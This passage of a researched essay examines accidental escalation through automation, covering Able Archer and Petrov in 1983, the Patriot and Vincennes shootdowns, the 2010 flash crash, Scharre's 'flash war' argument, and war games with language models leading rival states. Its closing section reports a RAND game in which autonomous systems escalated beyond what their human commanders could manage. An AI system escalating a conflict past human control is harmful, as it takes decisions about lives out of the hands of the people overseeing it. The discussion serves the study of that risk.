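From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, a yearly command-post exercise. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and used messages that simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert.

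The National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes declassified records, adds that participants consulted cells in Washington and London and sometimes mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". These features matched signs on the RYAN lists. In February the KGB had also told its stations that nuclear consultations within NATO would probably be a stage in preparing an attack.

According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters cabled its stations on 8 or 9 November, wrongly stating that US forces in Europe had gone on alert. It asked them to confirm this and to weigh several explanations, including a countdown to a surprise attack. The Advisory Board reports that the Soviets also reacted with more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years. They moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, put air forces in East Germany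 and Poland on heightened alert, and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of this alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. In the turn-by-turn example, this corresponds to a response ratio of zero, which ends an exchange however badly the other side has misread the last move. The Advisory Board thinks the American officers acted correctly but on instinct, since nobody had told them that Soviet thinking about a surprise attack might have changed.

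### Petrov's false alarm

Six weeks earlier, on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system had reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged it a false alarm. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* repeats the popular version, in which he broke protocol by not informing his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation.

Miles, by contrast, writes that Petrov dismissed the alarm immediately and that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion straight away, which means that it reached them. Neither Petrov nor the officers above him could decide to retaliate. The Advisory Board judged that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, those leaders might have had ten minutes or less to decide. That would have been very dangerous, but his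 confirmation alone would not have launched any weapons.

Petrov explained his doubts in interviews years later. He expected a real first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, and the system showed only five. He also did not fully trust the system, which he knew was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. These are recollections, and his account of five missiles does not fit well with Miles's description of the signal as a "mass launch".

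The radars could not have immediately confirmed or ruled out an attack. The Advisory Board estimates that those on the Soviet border gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, while Miles puts the satellites' warning at 25 minutes at most, so the radar screens could have stayed clear for about the first ten minutes of a real attack. To decide immediately, Petrov had to rely on what he knew about nuclear attacks and about the equipment.

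The KGB officers in London also had knowledge that contradicted the warning, since they lived in Britain and could see that it was not preparing for war. But their report of the blood drive reached Moscow without their opinion of it, whereas Petrov's superiors received his judgement along with the alarm.

### What Soviet leaders believed

American analysts at first thought the war scare was largely propaganda, and in May and August 1984 they told the President that Soviet leaders did not see a danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board rejected this assessment in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It believed that key Soviet leaders had really feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair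 trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years getting the Board's report released, considers it proof that the scare was real.

The Board also criticised the analysts' methods. It wanted them to rate separately how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. Propaganda might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation in 1984, but ignoring a real Soviet fear could have led to provocative exercises and war, whereas taking a pretended fear seriously would have done much less harm. This advice is sound even if the Board was wrong about 1983.

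Miles argues that it was wrong. Most claims of a near-war go back to Gordievsky, and nobody has found the cable he described. The East German military wrote beforehand that the exercise's nuclear scenario did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the scenario turned to nuclear use. Commanders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. The Advisory Board says only that the alert was evidently over by 11 November.

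Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and retired officials may not want to admit that they were frightened. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general at the time, insisted in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent", yet the Advisory Board cites a 1984 report in which he said it was. Andropov's views are also hard to determine. In July 1981, two months after warning KGB officers of a surprise attack, he told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

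Miles has the better case on November 1983, because he uses documents from the Soviet side, whose beliefs are in dispute. Fischer's CIA study had already concluded that Able Archer made more of an impression in the White House than in the Kremlin, although Fischer considered the wider war scare genuine. Miles's sources also show that wider fear of falling behind and of what a stronger United States might then do. The National Security Archive holds that the Soviets were both posturing and afraid. Reagan eventually concluded, "Maybe they are scared of us" (National Security Archive, 2013), and wanted to explore this with the Soviets face to face.

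If Soviet leaders did recognise Able Archer as an exercise, they had evidence from outside RYAN. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet listeners also monitored the hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognise a real order. Neither source relied on the signs that RYAN's stations counted, such as full car parks and blood drives, so either could have exposed a false alarm from the stations.

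## Air-defence crews and their machines: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Unlike Petrov, who could dismiss a false alarm but could not fire anything, air-defence crews can fire, and they may have only a minute to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft after its software wrongly reported incoming missiles. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a civilian route.

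### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows each object as a "track", and the software classifies the track by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria. The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with a code. A missing reply counts towards a hostile classification.

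One set of criteria described anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), these criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq.

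Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none" arrangement, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

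Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers intended it for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where they could accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to control each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army ended the war confident in the system.

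### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The crew sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted check, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either.

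The crew had no good way to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Even a short wait might have been enough, because the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

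This is operator lock-in, caused by a lack of both time and data. Automation bias may have contributed, since the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. In this case, the system misinterpreted the Tornado's flight, and events moved too quickly for the crew to correct the error. The case does not show two sides reacting to each other, because the Tornado was not responding to anything the battery had done.

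### An order to get ready

After this accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Hawley explains that the new precaution failed after electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

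The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker as it approaches. No ballistic missile was at the expected spot, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

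### A fighter and a radar

In a third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy surface-to-air missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Fighters carry receivers that warn the pilot when a radar is tracking them, and such a warning presumably prompted the attack.

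Of the three incidents, this one comes closest to an action-counteraction loop. One automated system, Patriot, triggered a warning from another aboard a fighter on the same side, and the pilot acted on it. But the exchange consisted of only one move and one reply. Patriot can also track an aircraft without preparing to shoot it down, so the incident does not prove that it had classified the fighter as hostile.

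### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft during a campaign of about 41,000 sorties. That is about one per 20,000 sorties, so most crews could have served through the whole campaign without seeing such an error. But real missiles were so rare that these two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements, and this is the relevant figure for a crew looking at an alarm.

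The Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships also lacked the links to share and compare their tracks. The Board considered Patriot's largely automatic procedures suitable for a heavy missile attack but not for a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

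Hawley is less confident that operators can provide this control. After 1991 the Army gave Patriot less experienced crews and trained them less, and much of the training was rote drills. A general asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone who spends most of the day watching a system that works. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

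Hawley has an interest in this account because he had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, and the Army's own board criticised the rote drills.

### The fight before flight 655

The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake. The cruiser was protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and its Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and missiles. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the US Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. During a battle with American forces in April 1988, Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible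 attack over the 4 July weekend.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the events of 3 July from the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony. At about 9:45 a.m. local time, Iranian gunboats fired near a helicopter that the Vincennes had sent to observe them. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Montgomery approached at high speed. Two boats turned towards them, which the Americans took as a sign of hostile intent, and at 10:13 the ships opened fire.

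Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Iran had started the engagement. But *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American diplomatic history association, places the Vincennes in Iranian territorial waters while it pursued the boats. If so, the Iranian crews may have seen their turn as defence against a foreign cruiser.

Four minutes after the ships opened fire, Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The regular flight was 27 minutes late and had nothing to do with the gunboats, but it came from where the Americans expected Iran's next move to begin. Crowe wrote that the captain, Will Rogers, "had every right to suspect" a connection until someone proved otherwise. The surface fight was a real exchange of moves, and the crew mistook the airliner for part of it.

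### Seven minutes

The Vincennes detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 10:17. A crew member labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a military transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and another crew member labelled the aircraft "F-14" on one of the large screens. At about the same time, a gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the control room.

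An officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. He had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals. At around 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who was passing reports to the officers, started calling out that the aircraft was descending. Within about 30 seconds of the first such report, Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner shortly after 10:24, killing all 290 people aboard.

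The crew's reports differed from the Aegis data on several points:

| | Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, a type that civilian aircraft use | Mode II, a military type |
| Altitude | Climbing, about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Steady course inside the civilian airway | Turning into an attack position |

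The military code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's query device accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which did not update as the aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds, the supervisor left the device set to the distance of Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

The altitude error is harder to explain, because the coordinator's own console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator called out distances, which were falling, and that others heard them as altitudes. The airliner did not pass through 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

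A reused track number may explain the wrong speed. The airliner was first track 4474 and then track 4131. At 10:22 a crew member called up 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. This is only a possible explanation, because Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link between ships.

The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, and he was concentrating on the boats. His senior air-warfare officer could have read the altitude on a nearby console but passed on the coordinator's reports without checking them. The officer testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

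The ship also broadcast repeated warnings, and the crew treated the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. But the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

Eighteen miles away, two men on the frigate USS Sides concluded that the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrim flight. They said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember it. Their captain had also judged the aircraft harmless to the Sides, partly because its course would not bring it close, but neither assessment reached Rogers.

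After the shooting, the Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14, and its headquarters passed this on as a confirmed kill. At 8 p.m., when headquarters already knew that an airliner was overdue, the ship's detailed report still described a descending F-14. Crowe repeated some of the errors in public, saying that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. As on the invented Ardan screen, "confirmed" meant only that a later report had repeated the first assessment. The tapes corrected that assessment only after the people on the aircraft had died.

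### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) use the Vincennes to show the danger of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

The US Department of Defense investigation contradicts this. As Crowe pointed out, Aegis could not identify aircraft types. The ship's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because military aircraft can use that mode too. Iranian military aircraft had done so, and had sometimes flown along civilian routes. The crew changed the aircraft's label to "F-14" from "unknown-assumed enemy", not from "airliner".

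The crew therefore disregarded the machine's measurements, mostly by not looking at them, rather than rejecting a conclusion it had produced. This resembles automation bias, except that the officers deferred to their colleagues instead of to software.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the correct data would have mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship would have counted as hostile anyway and could still have attacked from that height. His view calls for some caution because he had given the public the wrong figures himself, but he was right that a climbing aircraft could still have been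 dangerous.

### Two services, two ways of using automation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The two systems have similar abilities. Both can identify targets automatically or leave identification to people, and both can either recommend targets or fire on them unless somebody intervenes.

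Aegis and Patriot differ most clearly in how crews can divide up the work. Aegis has separate settings for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false tracks from the display, which a crew can switch on in any combination. Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. CSET describes the Army's practice as biased towards the system, and concludes that training, doctrine and certification can build such a bias into an organisation even when another organisation uses much the same technology differently.

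The Navy's approach gives people more choice over what to automate, but the crew of the Vincennes still made a fatal mistake while identifying an aircraft themselves. CSET accepts that reducing automation bias may not prevent every accident. The two cases are also too different to show which service's practice is safer, since one involved a ship in a gunfight and the other involved batteries on land waiting for missiles.

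### Trusting the machine less

If the crew who shot down the Tornado had trusted Patriot less, they might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself. But they would still have lacked the data link, and if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them.

The standby order was an attempt to trust Patriot less, but it led to the loss of the F/A-18 because the person who gave the final approval to fire did not realise they were giving it. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then forbade the batteries to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often too little time to request authorisation when a ballistic missile is approaching. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley also warns that operators who distrust the automation could be overwhelmed in an attack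 by many missiles at once.

The computers on the Vincennes had the correct altitude, so less trust in the machine would have been the wrong lesson. The Navy needed to make the altitude easier to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy planned to modify the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically.

It is more useful to separate what a system has measured from what a person or software has concluded. The Tornado really was descending without an IFF reply and flight 655 was approaching from a military airfield, but both were misidentified. A crew that asks what else could produce the same measurements might think of a broken transponder or a late airliner. This would not have helped with the F/A-18, because the missile track itself was false and only another sensor could have shown that nothing was there.

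The Army changed its training after 2003, and instructors now teach crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

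## The 2010 flash crash and the argument for a "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, automated systems in the American financial markets responded to one another thousands of times, and share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. There was no such loop in the Patriot and Vincennes cases, where the aircraft were not responding to anything the crews had done. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that rival armed forces could produce a similar "flash war", in which automated systems would escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene.

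The flash crash is easier to study than a military incident because the exchange recorded the time of every trade and the accounts on both sides.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their joint findings to 30 September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the central narrative of those findings in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trading records.

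Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company owned shares, and the sale would offset some of its losses if the market fell.

A program carried out the sale. Each minute, it aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. The company set no limit on the price or on how quickly the program could finish.

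High-frequency traders, who seldom hold many contracts for long and whose programs can send orders within milliseconds, bought some of the futures. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures and SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, both fell by about 3 percent.

The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts among themselves, which the joint report called a "hot potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for the 14 seconds from 2:45:13. These traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.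 The futures had lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4 percent. The company had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the halt, and the market recovered even though the company sold the rest afterwards.

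### Where output became input

The selling program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb. But a contract adds to volume each time somebody resells it. If the market trades 30,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If traders then resell contracts to each other until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even if nobody new wants to buy.

In the last seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only 200 to their holdings. Because the program aimed to sell 9 percent of trading volume, their trading alone set a target of about 2,400 more contracts to sell in the next minute, although the waiting buyers wanted fewer than 1,050. Like Belen's software, the program relied on a stand-in, and by then trading volume had become a misleading measure of buyers' demand.

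Under this rule, the loop would have grown by itself only if each contract the program sold generated more than 11 contracts of trading in the following minute, because 9 percent of 11 is just under one. With less trading than that, the program's sales would have risen and then levelled off. The published totals do not show how much trading each sale generated.

Many investors had also left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level. Each fall in prices triggered some of these orders, and the new sales pushed prices down further. Even after the futures began to recover, there were few buyers for such orders in individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

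The crash therefore supports the second step of the claim, in which each reply prompts another. It is much weaker evidence of operator lock-in, because the company chose its selling rule in advance and could have included a price limit.

### The dispute over the cause

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* reports that the regulators found that high-frequency trading was the main driver of the crash, but the regulators' joint report begins its account with the mutual fund company's sale. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

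Their explanation starts with what these traders do on an ordinary day. When only a few contracts remain on offer at the best price, a high-frequency trader buys them and then offers contracts at the next price up. In the three days before the crash, such traders made about 34 percent of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58 percent of those among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. Their selling before price falls followed the same pattern. In a calm market, this trading speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds. When almost everyone is selling, it uses up the remaining buyers' orders sooner and pushes the price down faster.

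In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the 16 most active of these accounts had behaved differently during the crash. They compared second-by-second changes in the accounts' holdings and in prices, and found that the relationship between the two did not change significantly while prices fell. The slower market makers, who also earn money as intermediaries between buyers and sellers, did change their behaviour. The journal version leaves out the sentence about what did and did not cause the crash. The high-frequency traders could still have amplified the crash without changing their behaviour, because trading that is harmless on most days can do damage when buyers are scarce. Shortly before the halt, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

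CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, played down the sale, noting that 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day and less than 9 percent of the trading while the sale lasted. This comparison shares the selling program's flaw of counting every resale. The amount the middlemen were willing to hold is a more useful benchmark. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the company's order.

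Other researchers looked for different causes. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the seller only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely trigger. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. Easley and colleagues found warning signs in the pattern of trading hours before the crash. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit".

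The best-supported account is that a large sale set off the crash in an already weak market and high-frequency traders made it worse. However, the regulators' joint report and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues are not independent sources, because the regulators based part of their narrative on an early draft of the paper.

### How a market circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker halts automated activity when a measured quantity passes a set limit. The CME's safeguard, called Stop Logic, checks whether a chain of stop orders is about to move the price past a limit, which for the E-Mini was six index points, or roughly half a percent. If so, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers, but traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then holds an auction to find a new starting price, and normal trading resumes.

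Most people cannot work out what has gone wrong in five seconds, but programs can submit many new orders in that time. Kirilenko and colleagues think short pauses help because nobody gains by being a millisecond faster while trading is stopped. Traders stop racing each other and meet in the auction, where buyers' orders can accumulate. In terms of the turn-by-turn example, such a pause can dampen the exchange as well as slow it. A single crash is not enough to prove this, since the price might have turned at that point without a pause. But the recovery began immediately after the pause, while the company still had more than half of its contracts to sell.

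The pause covered only the futures, so some individual shares could keep falling. After the 1987 crash, the New York Stock Exchange had introduced circuit breakers that stop all trading when a major index moves too fast. After 2010, regulators and exchanges added breakers for individual stocks. Governments and exchanges around the world also introduced or considered transaction taxes and limits on how many messages a trader may send. Kirilenko and colleagues preferred better-designed pauses, because high-frequency traders would pass the cost of a tax on to slower investors. None of these measures ended sudden swings, and the market for US government bonds had one on 15 October 2014.

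### Scharre's argument

In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre wrote that regulators had managed the risk of flash crashes with circuit breakers, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". The argument is that military competition rewards speed, that neither side can test its systems against the other's in advance, that the systems will therefore interact in ways that surprise both sides, and that nobody has the authority to stop them all.

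Scharre supports the premise about speed with a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines make worse decisions but make them faster. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by his employer, the Center for a New American Security, Scharre gives the example of a drone swarm so large that it overwhelms human defenders, who then automate their defences. As machines take over more tasks, people can no longer check everything the machines do and have to trust them.

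This pressure is real but may act slowly. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that many US officers want to keep people in control and that bureaucracy and military culture delay new technology. He thought large-scale combat too fast for people to manage might be 30 or 40 years away, but said the pace of AI progress keeps surprising him, so this estimate may be too long.

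The premise about testing is stronger. A military can run its software against a simulated enemy, but it does not have the enemy's code. It can count an opponent's aircraft, but it may have to fight a battle to learn how their swarming algorithms compare. Scharre makes an exception for a long war like the one in Ukraine, where each side can collect data on the other. Trading firms also hide their algorithms from each other, but those algorithms interact in the market every day. If they could still produce a crash, military systems that have never interacted could certainly behave in ways their owners do not expect.

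The crash is also good evidence for the premise about surprise, because it did not depend on a malfunction. The selling program followed its rule, the high-frequency traders behaved as usual, and CME Group reported that its controls had worked as designed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains that sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Selling early in a falling market protects the seller but deepens the fall. Likewise, software designed to win a battle may recommend an attack that starts a larger war.

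Scharre adds that people can follow deliberately vague orders, such as an order to defend themselves without starting a war. He doubts that a machine would reliably understand the consequences as people do. If a machine does something unexpected, the other side also has to guess whether the government that deployed it intended the action.

The CME could halt all trading in E-Minis without traders' consent. No one has that power in war, where, as Scharre puts it, there is no way to "call timeout". Each side can stop its own systems, but this may leave it exposed if the other side continues. Some proposals would use treaties to build circuit breakers into military systems, but a treaty would still work only if each side obeyed it.

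Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a flash war could happen, because speed alone does not make an exchange escalate.

### Where the analogy holds and where it weakens

The comparison is closest where systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one system's output reaches another quickly, with little chance for anyone to step in. The futures and the shares were coupled because arbitrageurs traded in both. Military systems would be similarly coupled if one side's drones changed course whenever the other side's did. In both settings, each owner knows only its own part of the combined system.

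Physical movement is slower. Scharre estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, depending on the range, and that an exchange of missile attacks might last several hours. A missile that took 20 minutes would not have landed in the 13 minutes it took the futures to fall. Even a very fast ground invasion would take days.

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| High-frequency traders pass 27,000 contracts around | 14 seconds |
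| Cyberattacks disable digital infrastructure | Seconds, in some Russian attacks on Ukraine |
| A Patriot crew decides whether to fire | About a minute, in the Tornado case |
| Missiles reach their targets | About 20 minutes at some ranges |
| Two sides exchange missile attacks | Several hours |
| An army invades by land | Days to a couple of weeks |

Travel time offers less protection than the table suggests, because a side can reply when it detects a launch instead of waiting for the missile to land. A government that fears losing its own missiles on the ground has a reason to reply early. Jamming and radar activation take effect almost at once, as they did on the river between Arda and Belen. Extra time also does little for leaders who are locked in.

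Leaders can also choose not to respond. Scharre says there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, though there are many of miscalculation. He does not expect a collision between, say, American and Chinese drones to cause a full-scale war unless leaders already want one. Leaders might still feel they had to retaliate to avoid looking weak, especially if people had died.

The flash crash is a poor guide to what happens when one side in a military crisis holds back. Traders who withdrew from the market on 6 May made the crash worse because sellers needed buyers. A commander who does nothing usually removes the opponent's reason for the next move, as Perroots did in 1983. Restraint may therefore work better in a military crisis than it did in the market, unless the opponent is an aggressor.

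The market's quick recovery is also no reason to expect a flash war to end quickly. Shares in healthy companies were still worth money at 2:45, so buyers had a reason to return once prices had fallen far enough, and exchanges could cancel some of the most extreme trades. In a war, the deaths from a missile strike give the other side a new reason to fight. The strike also can't be undone, so even a flash war that people stopped within minutes could do permanent damage.

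### The domains closest to market speed

Scharre expects automation to advance fastest in cyber operations, because software can act there without moving anything physical. A conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes, and both attackers and defenders will feel pressure to let machines decide. Malicious software can also spread far beyond its target. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, although its safeguards kept it from doing harm there. NotPetya, a Russian program without such safeguards, spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage.

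These cases show that an automated attack can get beyond the control of the people who released it. Scharre does not describe either attack as setting off an automated counterattack, so they do not show a feedback loop. A closer match to the crash would be defensive software that responds to an intrusion by disabling the attacker's network, which then triggers the same response from the attacker's software.

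Missile defence already works at a speed that people struggle to match. Patriot and Aegis can fire automatically, though Scharre notes that crews have rarely used such modes in combat. A defensive system also has a natural stopping point, because it runs out of targets once the incoming missiles are gone. It could become part of a feedback loop if it fired at an aircraft that was not attacking, or if the other side's software misclassified an interceptor as an attack.

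## War games with automated systems or language models on both sides

A war game lets researchers repeat the same crisis and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a market crash or a real incident. In some of the games below, people commanded imaginary automated forces or decided how to respond to the loss of a drone. In others, large language models led the rival countries, and each model's move became part of the input to the others' next moves. The language-model games test the second step of the claim, that each side's replies influence the other's, more directly than any historical case. They can't test operator lock-in because no people took part.

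### Automated forces commanded by people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, reports on a war game set in a future Asia. In the scenario, as lead author Yuna Wong describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the strongest power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems.

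Wong's team asked whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation, and Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways the people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

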